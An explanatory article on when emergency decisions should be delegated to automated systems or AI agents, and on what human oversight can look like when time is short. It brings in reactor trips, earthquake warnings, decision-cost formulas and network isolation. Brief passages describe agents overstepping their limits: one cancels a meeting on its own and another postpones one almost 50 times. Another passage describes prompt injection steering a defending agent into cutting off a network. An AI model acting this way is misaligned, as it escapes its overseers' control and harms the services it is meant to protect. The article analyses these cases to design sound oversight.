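# Delegating high-stakes emergency decisions to automated systems with human oversight

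## What it means to give a machine authority in an emergency

Delegating an emergency decision to an automated system means permitting it in advance to act without asking a person first. The practice is old. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down, and some commuter trains brake when an earthquake begins, without anyone approving the action at the time. The newer question is whether AI models, which can assess an unfamiliar situation and choose a response, should have the same kind of permission.

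On the afternoon of 23 April 2026, Unit 1 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia was running at full power when the valves that feed steam to its turbine began to close. As they closed slowly, over about a minute, pressure in the reactor rose until the protection system shut the reactor down. Operators then stabilised the plant and removed the remaining heat by sending steam to the condenser. The plant notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about three and a half hours later. The cause of the valve movement was still unknown, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2026* (2026).

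Engineers call a sudden shutdown of this kind a scram or a trip. Under the definition in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, either the machinery or an operator can start one, so operators keep the authority to shut down a reactor even though the machinery also has it. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally by the trade site NukeWorker, lists 460 automatic and 314 manual scrams at US reactors since 2011.

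For the purposes of delegation, an emergency is a situation in which a wrong decision could do grave harm, there is little time to decide, and some of the information needed to decide is missing. A drought has high stakes and plenty of uncertainty, but it allows months to decide, while the Hatch event allowed about a minute. The NRC filed that event under the regulatory class "Non Emergency", which fits the outcome, since the shutdown worked and the public was in no danger, but the protection system had to act before anyone could know the outcome.

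The cause of a scram is often unknown right afterwards, says Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who formerly ran the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project, in The Keystone's *Talen Energy reports automatic shutdown at Luzerne County nuclear power plant*. The owner in that case had 60 days to find it. The machine doesn't need a diagnosis because shutting down is a sound response to excess pressure, whatever caused it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might unfold, makes the general point that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before people understand the problem behind it.

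### Authority, advice and access

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the commuter railway around San Francisco, first relied on supervisors to stop trains during earthquakes, then automated the decision. For years, instruments along the track set off an alarm in the control center when the ground shook hard enough, and supervisors decided whether to radio train operators to make an emergency stop. In 2011 the railway connected its sensors to automatic braking. According to BART, it added data from more than 200 seismic stations across Northern California in August 2012, so that trains can start slowing before the shaking reaches them.

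The alarm bell was a warning that drew attention to a condition and left the response to the supervisors. A computer recommendation to stop would have been advice. In both arrangements, the trains keep moving until a person acts. Delegated authority is permission, granted in advance, for a system to act without a person's prior approval. BART granted that permission when it connected the sensors to the brakes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such a step removes a chance to review the decision beforehand, and that it can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can reverse them.

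Delegated authority needs a written mandate that states what triggers it, which actions it allows, how long it lasts and who can end it. BART's earthquake system has a narrow mandate, described in BART's *Earthquake Safety*. It slows trains to 27 miles per hour when the calculated shaking intensity exceeds IV, the level of light shaking. Slowing from the top speed of 70 takes about 20 seconds. Control-center staff then check the intensity, the alarms and any reports of damage, and decide what to do next.

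Technical access is different from authority. An AI agent (a program built around an AI model that can take actions as well as produce text) may have an administrator's password and so be able to reconfigure a network that nobody has authorised it to touch. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki want any assessment to cover both what a system can cause and what it is permitted to do. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a study of AI systems that produce images, interfaces and other work, treats correctness and authority as separate questions, so a model can be right and confident about an action without being authorised to take it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) argues that autonomy is also distinct from authority in supply chains. An agent might be able to run a warehouse unaided and still need a manager's signature on every large order.

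Authority can also be granted in degrees. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes that an agent defending a computer network be allowed to impose rapid, temporary containment on its own authority, but need an operator's confirmation before any lasting change of policy. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that developers should write such tiers down as requirements. They object that current practice buries them in prompts and tool settings.

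*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. Institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual acts, and the paper's "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that such rules cover. An action *a* falls inside the envelope if

Pr(*a* meets every condition of the mandate, given the evidence) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) scores the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Inside the envelope the system acts, at its boundary the system must ask, and outside it the system must escalate or abstain. This suits office work better than emergencies. The threshold depends on the severity of the action and takes no account of the harm of waiting, yet when seconds count, asking and abstaining both let the emergency run on.

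### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement by a person's place relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action before the system carries it out. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the system decides and acts without them. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of in-the-loop weapons, which can select targets and use force only on a human command.

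A system has delegated authority when it can act without human approval, which is true of both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop arrangements. A supervisor can stop an action before it starts only during the veto window, the time between the system announcing the action and carrying it out. If that window is half a second, an on-the-loop arrangement is effectively out-of-the-loop because the supervisor has too little time to intervene.

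The labels also mislead when people don't say which action they apply to. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, warns that many people who use them never define which loop they mean. In 2012 Kevin Copley, then BART's manager of computer systems engineering, said that the railway was "taking the person out of the loop". This was true only of the first slowdown, because supervisors still decide whether trains should come to a full stop and wait.

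### Missed emergencies and false activations

A system with authority to act can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to act when the situation calls for it, which is a missed emergency, or act when there is no emergency, which is a false activation.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system that BART uses, alerted the public to a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the system, and USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Faulty communications corrupted the readings from three, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert the system had delivered.

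Implanted defibrillators, which shock a heart out of a dangerous rhythm without consulting the patient or a doctor, make this error much more often. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (Bjeloševič, Olejník and colleagues, 2026) followed 49 young patients in Slovakia over 14 years and classed 34 of their 83 shocks as inappropriate. The causes included a fast pulse from exercise and a broken lead.

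The obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before the system acts, but this usually means missing more emergencies. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) measured this tradeoff for earthquake warnings, which must go out too quickly for a scientist to approve them. They assumed a system with perfect information about the size and location of every earthquake the moment it starts. The only remaining source of error was that shaking at a given spot typically differs from the best prediction by a factor of about two. They then simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity, and varied how likely damage had to be before the system sent an alert.

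| Alert if the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that were false | Loss avoided if damage costs 100 times the action | Loss avoided if damage costs 3 times the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 72% | 31% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 70% | 71% | −8% |

The percentages caught, missed and false are Minson and colleagues' results. The loss columns follow from their cost formula, which simplifies to

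loss avoided = *c* × (1 − 1/(*p* × *r*)),

where *c* is the share of damaging earthquakes caught, *p* the share of alerts that are true, and *r* the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the protective action. Each earthquake caught comes with 1/*p* actions, because the user also pays for the false alerts. The most sensitive setting is easily the best for someone who only has to get under a desk. For a user whose precautions cost a third of the damage they prevent, the same setting is worse than having no warning system.

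Minson and colleagues class a reactor scram as an expensive action, at more than $250 million, and doubt that earthquake alerts are a good reason to trigger one. That figure looks high for an ordinary trip, since US reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after one, according to NukeWorker. Still, the comparison with Hatch shows that a machine's authority should depend on the trigger and the action together. It may be right to let a machine shut down a reactor when the reactor's own pressure is over the limit, but not when the trigger is a forecast of shaking.

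The trade-off holds when only the threshold changes. Better evidence can reduce both errors, and Minson and colleagues estimate that predicting from observed ground motion could cut the variability by about 20%. But the faster a system must act, the less evidence it can wait for, and USGS is now trying to prevent false alerts while keeping detection very fast.

Sometimes the threshold was in the wrong place. Doctors used to set defibrillators to react quickly and at relatively low heart rates, believing that delay would kill patients. Randomised trials cited in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* found that higher rate cutoffs and longer detection times reduced inappropriate treatment. Fainting did not become significantly more common, and patients with the higher cutoffs had a lower risk of death.

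### Three kinds of decision-maker

The first emergency machines were mechanical, like the safety valve on a steam boiler, which opens when the pressure overcomes a spring or weight. Engineers later built the same principle into relays and software, for reactors and eventually for aircraft. Since 2014, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* has pulled up fighter jets that were about to hit the ground. Later systems included ones that learn from data and, now, AI agents. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes this history as two centuries of progress from mechanised production lines to systems that decide with minimal human involvement.

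Fixed protective logic applies a rule that people wrote, such as "shut down if pressure exceeds this limit". The calculation behind the rule may be elaborate, as at BART, but engineers chose the quantity, the limit and the response. A narrow learned system learns its rule from examples and applies it to one set question. A model in a factory controller, for instance, might classify a machine's readings as normal or abnormal. Testers can count its mistakes on new examples, although its accuracy may decline as conditions move away from the training data. A general AI model interprets open-ended situations. For example, it may have to infer from a network's logs and messages whether the network is under attack, what is happening and which response fits.

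*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a guide for operators of industrial equipment, makes a similar distinction. Nine cybersecurity and security agencies from seven countries produced it, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies. The guide counts some safety shutdown systems among the established forms of automation. It says large language models, the technology behind most general AI models, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment, because they are unreliable and can fabricate information. That is a judgement about a class of technology, and a good enough model could overturn it, but this would require evidence about that particular model.

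The safety record of a system with fixed rules is not evidence of how well a general AI model would interpret an emergency. Suppose a reactor's pressure trip, which shuts the reactor down when pressure passes a set limit, has worked in every emergency that required it for thirty years. That record is good evidence that the sensors and control rods work and that the engineers chose a sensible limit. But the engineers decided what high pressure would mean, and how the system should respond, before the plant opened. A general model would have to interpret the situation during the emergency, possibly from information unlike anything in its tests, which the trip never had to do.

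The model's past record is also harder to rely on. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. The agent around the model also changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists new prompts, tools, memories and subagents among the ways this happens, and adds that the agent's surroundings can drift outside the tested conditions even when the agent stays the same.

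Organisations already trust people to interpret open-ended situations, often on thin evidence. But the same paper points out that employees work within a system of professional duties, career incentives and penalties that does not transfer directly to software.

Part of the record from older automatic systems still applies if a general model's authority is narrow. If the model is allowed only to trip a reactor, for example, decades of experience still show that the control rods will drop and that the plant can cope with a shutdown. The model's judgement about when to order a shutdown is untested.

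## When an emergency decision should not wait for a person

Nuclear regulators decide whether an emergency response should wait for a person partly by how soon it is needed. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant's safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and to cope without human help for about that long. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, explains how a plant's owner should show that operators can safely handle a slower fault.

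The owner has to establish how much time is available and how much time a person needs. To find the time available, engineers model the fault and the plant. They work out how soon the instruments will alert the operators and the latest moment a safety system can start and still make the plant safe. The time a person needs includes noticing the alarm, diagnosing the fault, planning a response and carrying it out. It can be estimated by analysing the task step by step, running it in a simulator or watching people do it.

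ONR normally does not count operators' safety actions in the first 30 minutes after the alarm, however quick the operators are. Suppose the alarm sounds one minute into a fault, the operators need 12 minutes to work out what is wrong, and the response takes another 5. They would probably finish by minute 18, but the owner must assume that they start the response at minute 31 and finish at minute 36. If the safety system has to be running by minute 40, the plan passes with four minutes to spare. If it has to be running by minute 25, the owner should automate the response, even though the operators would probably have finished in time.

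The 30-minute figure is a design principle, meant to make designers build safety systems that can handle the start of an event without human action. The rationale is that people are most likely to make mistakes then, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure did not come from a systematic study of how long operators take, which would give a different answer for each fault and each plant.

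Other authorities use similar figures but measure them from different starting points. ONR counts from when the operators learn of the problem, while the association of western European regulators counts from the fault itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions and 60 for work elsewhere on the site. In the United States, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests for deciding whether an operator could take a safety action or the designers had to automate it.

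ONR allows exceptions to the 30-minute rule. The owner of a facility simpler than a power reactor can argue that diagnosis takes less than half an hour. An existing plant can rely on faster human action if its owner shows that automation is not reasonably practicable, that the alarm is unmistakable, and that the response is simple and well rehearsed. Operators may also start a safety system early, but they may not cancel one that is working correctly. The rule does not apply to accidents worse than the plant was designed for, but ONR wants inspectors to be very cautious about claims of quick human action in these cases, because operators have met such events only in exercises.

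The guide's example of a justified exception is a crane driver, who might get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes. The driver is already watching the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response to all of them is to stop the crane. These conditions would also make the decision easy to automate. People are most useful in slower, more unusual faults, where most of the work is diagnosis.

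### How often people and machines fail to respond

In *Item B-17*, a 1982 evaluation of whether to automate more operator actions, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in every 10,000 times a real emergency requires them to act. They assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 times during the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later.

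These were planning assumptions rather than measurements. The NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis very large and warned that a more detailed study could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, concluding that plants had by then dealt with the concern through better training, their own simulators, reviews of their particular risks, and emergency procedures based on symptoms.

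If the assumptions are roughly right, extra time makes people ten times more reliable, and automatic controls are still ten times more reliable than people who have that time. But these figures cover only missed emergencies, so a machine that shut down its reactor every hour would score extremely well. The case for waiting for a person depends largely on preventing false activations, so a fair comparison has to weigh both kinds of error.

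### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose an alarm has sounded, and a machine can either respond at once or wait for a person's approval. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the alarm is real
- *L*, the loss if a real emergency goes unanswered
- *C*, the cost of a false activation
- *h*, the chance that waiting makes the response too late
- *f*, the chance that the person approves a false alarm

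Assume that timely action averts the whole of *L*, and that the person approves every real alarm. Acting at once does harm only when the alarm is false, so its expected cost is

(1 − *p*)*C*.

Waiting does harm when the alarm is real and approval comes too late, or when the alarm is false and the person approves the action anyway. Its expected cost is

*phL* + (1 − *p*)*fC*.

The third option is to ignore the alarm, which has an expected loss of *pL*. The table compares all three options when the alarm has a 20% chance of being real, the loss is 100, and the person approves 30% of false alarms.

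| Cost of a false activation (*C*) | Chance that waiting is too late (*h*) | Act at once | Wait for a person | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.8 | 1.24 | 20 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 241 | 20 |

When a false activation costs 1 and waiting is too late 5% of the time, the machine should act at once, even though four alarms in five are false. If waiting is too late only 1% of the time, it should wait. In general, acting at once is cheaper than waiting if

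*h* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* / (*pL*),

which comes to 2.8% when *C* is 1.

Assuming that people approve every real alarm makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose the person wrongly rejects 1% of real emergencies, a figure borrowed from the NRC's assumed failure rate for operators under stress. A wrong rejection has the same effect as a late approval, so waiting is then worthwhile only if approval comes too late less than about 1.8% of the time, rather than 2.8%.

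### Actions that cannot be undone

When a false activation causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 800 for acting at once, 241 for waiting for a person, and 20 for doing nothing. Almost all of the 241 comes from the person approving 30% of the false alarms. With these numbers, human review is better than ignoring the alarm only if the reviewer approves fewer than about 2.4% of false alarms. Nobody should take a drastic action on evidence this weak unless a person reviews it first and can reject nearly all false alarms.

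*C* is often large because nobody can undo the action. If a false activation does damage at a steady rate until someone reverses it, reversing it in half the time halves the damage. Fast review after the action can therefore make up for the lack of review before it. For example, BART staff review its automatic slowdown afterwards. A reversible action can still be disruptive, however, as the slow return to full power after a reactor trip shows.

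An irreversible action does not always need a person's approval, because a missed emergency may be irreversible too. The rule depends on the ratio of *C* to *L*, so if both were a thousand times larger in the table's top row, acting at once would still be the better choice. A better reason for extra caution is that estimates of *p* and *f* are often wrong. An organisation can correct them after a series of minor mistakes, but it may not get the chance after a disastrous one.

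### When the numbers are unknown

A rough estimate of *p* is often enough. If *C* is 1 and *h* is 5%, acting at once is better than waiting whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 12%. Engineers who can only put that chance between 20% and 60% can still conclude that acting at once is better. If their range is 1% to 30%, it falls on both sides of the threshold, and they need better evidence or a milder action.

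*p* can be much lower than the accuracy of the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal events, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. Only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real, because normal events are so much more common. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. The problem is worse for warnings of nuclear attack because real attacks are so rare. For a new kind of emergency, there may be no base rate, in which case *p* is a matter of judgement.

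Uncertainty about *C*, the harm done by a false activation, is more dangerous, because a small chance of very large harm can outweigh everything else. Take the case in which the expected harm is 0.8 from acting at once and 1.24 from waiting, and add a 1% chance that a false activation does 1,000 units of harm instead of 1. The average harm from a false activation rises to about 11. The expected harm is then 8.8 from acting at once and 3.6 from waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice. Before an organisation grants authority, it should therefore find an upper limit for the harm a false activation could do. If it can't, it can try to impose one by restricting how much of the system the machine can affect and for how long.

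### Asking, buying time and acting

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a more general version of this reasoning in 1999. Horvitz worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. The program estimated the probability that the user wanted help. It then weighed four possible outcomes, since it could help or not help, and the user might or might not want it. As the probability rises, acting becomes more attractive relative to doing nothing, and at some threshold, *p*\*, the two have equal expected utility. The program should act above the threshold and hold back below it. In the terms used here,

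*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the program can also ask the user, it has two thresholds instead of one. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The cost rule gives the same pattern. With *C* at 1 and *h* at 5%, the best policy is to ignore alarms with less than a 0.3% chance of being real, ask a person about those between 0.3% and 12%, and act at once on the rest. If *C* is 1,000, the thresholds rise to 76% and 99.3%.

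The range in which asking is best disappears whenever *h* + *f* is 1 or more, whatever the stakes. For example, someone who answers too late 60% of the time and approves 40% of false alarms adds nothing, so the machine might as well choose between acting and doing nothing without asking.

If the user didn't reply, LookOut, an email assistant, apologised and disappeared from the screen. That default is sensible for email, but in an emergency someone has to decide in advance what the system will do if nobody replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studied this problem with software agents that managed a research group's meetings. In the earliest version, an agent that asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent decided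 for itself. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The time limit failed because a person's silence is not evidence that the agent is competent to decide. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance. The agent can hand the decision to a person, take it back, or accept some loss to postpone the deadline. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide", and D for a step that postpones the deadline, such as delaying a meeting. HDA means asking the human, postponing the deadline if no answer comes, and then letting the agent decide.

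For a strategy that asks a person and gives the decision to the agent at time *T*, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*)[*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)].

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that none has come by *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, assumed constant, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until *t*. The integral covers cases where the person answers by *T*, and the last term covers cases where the agent has to decide.

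The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. If losses never start to build up faster than before and the chance of a reply stays constant, the agent should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. Acting to gain time is worthwhile when it prevents more loss during the wait than it causes. It helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer or is unlikely ever to answer.

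In this model, *h* can be estimated from how long people take to reply. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, a 15-minute deadline gives an *h* of 5% at a desk and 78% on a handheld. For handheld users, a reviewer who approves 30% of false alarms is no use, because *h* + *f* exceeds 1.

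Moving the deadline for the person at the desk from 15 minutes to 23 cuts *h* from 5% to 1%. When *C* is 1, this lowers the loss from waiting from 1.24 to 0.44, which is less than the 0.8 from acting at once. Gaining the extra eight minutes is therefore worthwhile if doing so adds a loss of no more than 0.36. The machine would still need delegated authority to gain that time, but only for a mild action.

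The evidence for the method is modest. The agents used it around the clock for several months and made thousands of sensible decisions, but these were about meetings and presentations. The structure of the problem applies to emergencies better than these results do. Because users wanted guarantees, the researchers also let them forbid or require particular actions regardless of what the agent calculated, which may be useful in emergencies too.

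### Cutting off a network under attack

A defender can often stop a cyberattack from spreading by disconnecting the affected systems, but disconnecting them by mistake may interrupt the service the defender wants to protect.

AI is making delay more dangerous by letting attackers work faster. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) takes its main evidence on AI capability from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. The tests show that an attack may no longer have to pause for a human attacker at each stage, but they don't measure how often a particular utility's staff would respond too late. The model dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

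Defenders can't simply copy attackers, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out in *One does not simply defend agentically*. The cost rule suggests one reason. An attacker usually loses little from a failed attempt, so the attacker's *C* is close to zero, but a defender's mistake could cut off electricity or water.

In July 2026 the Australian and American cybersecurity agencies and their partners published advice on isolating the computers that run essential equipment. ASD's ACSC (2026) gives the example of a fictitious electricity transmission company with a five-step plan. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts the links between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other control networks. The last step is complete isolation. The agencies want organisations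 to define the trigger for each step in advance, which would supply part of a mandate.

Under this rule, whether to wait for a person depends on the step. Suppose again that the alarm has a 20% chance of being real, a real attack would cause a loss of 100, and the reviewer approves 30% of false alarms. But now the attack moves so fast that waiting for the reviewer means acting too late half the time. The losses from a false activation below are invented to show how the decision changes.

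| Action | Cost of a false activation | Act at once | Wait for a person | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block remote access | 1 | 0.8 | 10.2 | 20 |
| Isolate completely, with little preparation | 30 | 24 | 17.2 | 20 |
| Isolate completely, after thorough preparation | 10 | 8 | 12.4 | 20 |

Blocking remote access is an obvious decision to delegate to an automated system. It may also give a person enough time to decide on the later steps, as in Scerri and colleagues' strategies. Whether a machine should be able to isolate the whole network depends on how well the organisation can work without its outside connections. In *CI Fortify* (2025), ASD's ACSC asks operators to be able to run vital systems in isolation for three months while maintaining critical services. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) says the equivalent American programme aims to let essential services continue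 during an emergency instead of shutting down completely. This kind of preparation makes a false activation less harmful, which strengthens the case for automation even if the AI does not improve.

Even with preparation, isolation forces staff to work manually and interrupts communication with other utilities, according to the July guidance. Over a longer period, systems miss security updates, and staff may bring in infections on the removable drives they use to transfer data. An organisation can't be sure of its *C* until it has tested the isolation of all vital systems together, which the guidance recommends because testing only some of them may not reveal every dependency.

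Official advice on AI agents is more restrictive than the rule. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by ASD's ACSC and five agencies from other countries, says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. It also says that a person should approve any high-impact action, and that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Under this advice, an AI agent should not isolate a power company's control network without human approval. But the document also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, which is itself a delegated emergency action, though one that people can easily reverse.

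The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but none of these measures the harm caused by delay. They also recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. This works well when stopping is safe, but during an attack it lets the attacker continue. A stronger reason for this caution is that *p* is hard to estimate, because an attacker can influence it. The guidance describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. An attacker who wants a blackout might not have to break into the control system if false evidence could lead the defending agent to disconnect it.

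Emergency decisions can also become harder to reverse after an organisation has authorised a system to make them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually replace human labour in US infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. A false isolation that did little harm when experienced staff could run the plant by hand may do serious harm ten years later, so the organisation needs to estimate *C* again as its workforce changes.

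For now, the rule supports letting a machine take the early, easily reversed steps, using triggers and time limits that people have set in advance. People should normally make the decision to isolate a network completely if nobody has tested doing so. If an organisation has tested complete isolation and found that services keep running, the case for automating it is much stronger. The organisation would still need to know how often the particular AI model raises false alarms on the network it would defend.

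## What human oversight can consist of when time is short

If a power company lets software block remote access without asking anyone, its staff can still oversee it. They decide beforehand what the software may do, they may be able to stop it while it acts, and they can often undo the action later. The less time an emergency allows, the more of this oversight has to happen before and after the software acts.

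| Form of oversight | What it can catch | Time people need | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the mandate | Foreseeable errors, and actions too harmful to allow | Weeks or months | The system has no authority |
| Approval | False alarms and excessive responses | Enough to notice, diagnose and decide | The system holds |
| Veto | The same errors as approval | The same, within a fixed window | The system acts |
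| Abort | Errors that show only once the action has begun | Less than the action takes to finish | The action runs to its end |
| Review and reversal | False activations, missed emergencies, side effects | Hours to weeks | The effects last until a time limit ends them |
| Renewal or withdrawal | Changes in the system, the staff or the threat | Days to months | The authority expires, if it has an end date |

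Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, add a fourth mode, "human-in-command", to the familiar three of human out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop. In this mode, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the system works within them. They would fully automate millisecond load balancing on a power grid, give a supervisor an override during steady operation, require prior approval for restoring service, and use human-in-command for crisis management. One system can use several modes at once or switch between them.

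The scheme draws on law, technical standards and crisis research, but the paper does not test it. People decide badly under stress, so human command is useful in a fast emergency mainly when people have set the limits in advance.

### Writing the mandate

Take the fictitious transmission company in the Australian guidance, whose first step against an attack is to stop remote workers from reaching its control systems. An invented mandate for that step might read:

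- The software may act if two sensors on the control network each detect a login from an unknown device within one minute.
- It may block remote access by staff, and do nothing else.
- Each block ends after 60 minutes unless the shift supervisor extends it, and the software may impose at most two blocks a day.
- The authority expires on 30 June unless the head of operations renews it.
- The shift supervisor and the head of operations can each suspend the authority at any time.

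A reviewer can check the records afterwards to see whether the trigger was met. "When the network is under attack" would be a much weaker trigger, because the software would decide what counts as an attack. A company that wants a general AI model's judgement may have to accept some of that vagueness, but it can still add a second condition that does not depend on the model, such as an alarm from a separate sensor.

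Without the limit of two blocks a day, the software could keep staff out all week through repeated blocks that each stayed within the 60-minute limit, much as one of Scerri and colleagues' agents kept postponing the same meeting.

The 60-minute duration limits the harm from one false activation, while the June expiry date forces someone to review whether the original reasons for the authority still hold. But if nobody remembers to renew the authority, the company is left without protection. In UK nuclear licensing, a condition that ONR cites addresses this kind of risk by forbidding anyone to operate a plant unless suitable safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order. A power company can't stop supplying electricity because a mandate has lapsed, so it needs an early reminder to renew and enough staff to do the job by hand.

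Someone who can suspend the software's authority to act has to be on duty whenever the software is running. The suspension must work even when the software is misbehaving, so it should run through equipment that the software cannot alter. Because an attacker would want to switch off the defence first, a suspension should require proof of identity and set off an alarm.

No mandate can anticipate every situation, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an automated system may freeze, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically when it faces one that no rule covers. A short list of permitted actions limits the damage a wrong response can do, though it doesn't make the system respond correctly.

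### Approving, vetoing and aborting

Approval and override take a person about the same time, though Sharma and Pursiainen treat the difference between them as the crucial one. If understanding the message and responding takes 90 seconds, a 20-second veto window delays every real response and stops no false responses. The cost rule for approval also applies to a veto window if *h* is the chance that the window makes a real response too late and *f* is the chance that the supervisor lets a false alarm through.

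Suppose the alarm has a 20% chance of being real, an unanswered emergency causes a loss of 100, a false activation causes a loss of 10, and the supervisor vetoes half of the false alarms. The veto window then prevents an expected loss of 4. It is worth having if it makes 5% of real responses too late, which adds an expected loss of 1, but not if it makes 30% too late, which adds 6.

An abort stops an action after it has started. It works well when the action proceeds in stages, such as closing network links one at a time, because the supervisor can keep the remaining links open. It may be dangerous when a half-finished action is worse than either finishing or never starting. The mandate should therefore specify what condition an abort leaves the equipment in.

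### When nobody answers

Approval and veto differ most when nobody replies. If the deadline for a reply has passed and no one will arrive in time to decide, the system can only act or do nothing. By Horvitz's threshold, acting is then the safer default when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If an unanswered emergency causes a loss of 100, that threshold is about 1% when a false activation causes a loss of 1, 23% when it causes a loss of 30, and 91% when it causes a loss of 1,000. If an alarm has a 20% chance of being real and no one answers, the system should act in the first case and hold in the other two. How often people fail to answer doesn't affect which default is better, but it does affect how much is lost by choosing the wrong one.

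The *p* in this rule is the probability that the emergency is real given that nobody answered, and silence can change it a great deal. Suppose an alarm suggests a 20% probability that a pilot has passed out. An unconscious pilot never responds, and a healthy one fails to respond 5% of the time, so silence raises the probability to about 83%. Suppose another alarm suggests a 20% probability of an attack, and the engineer on call sleeps through 40% of messages whether or not there is one. Silence then leaves the probability at 20%. If the harm from a false activation is 30, the system should act in the pilot's case but not in the engineer's.

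Whether the system waits or acts when staff don't answer, an attacker can exploit that default. If it waits, cutting the staff's phones disables the defence. If it acts, someone who wants a shutdown can fake an alarm and then keep the staff from answering. A mild temporary action is often a better default than doing nothing or shutting down fully, because it slows a real attack and someone who fakes an alarm gains little from it.

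### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and both put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's Garmin emergency systems then engaged automatically, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*.

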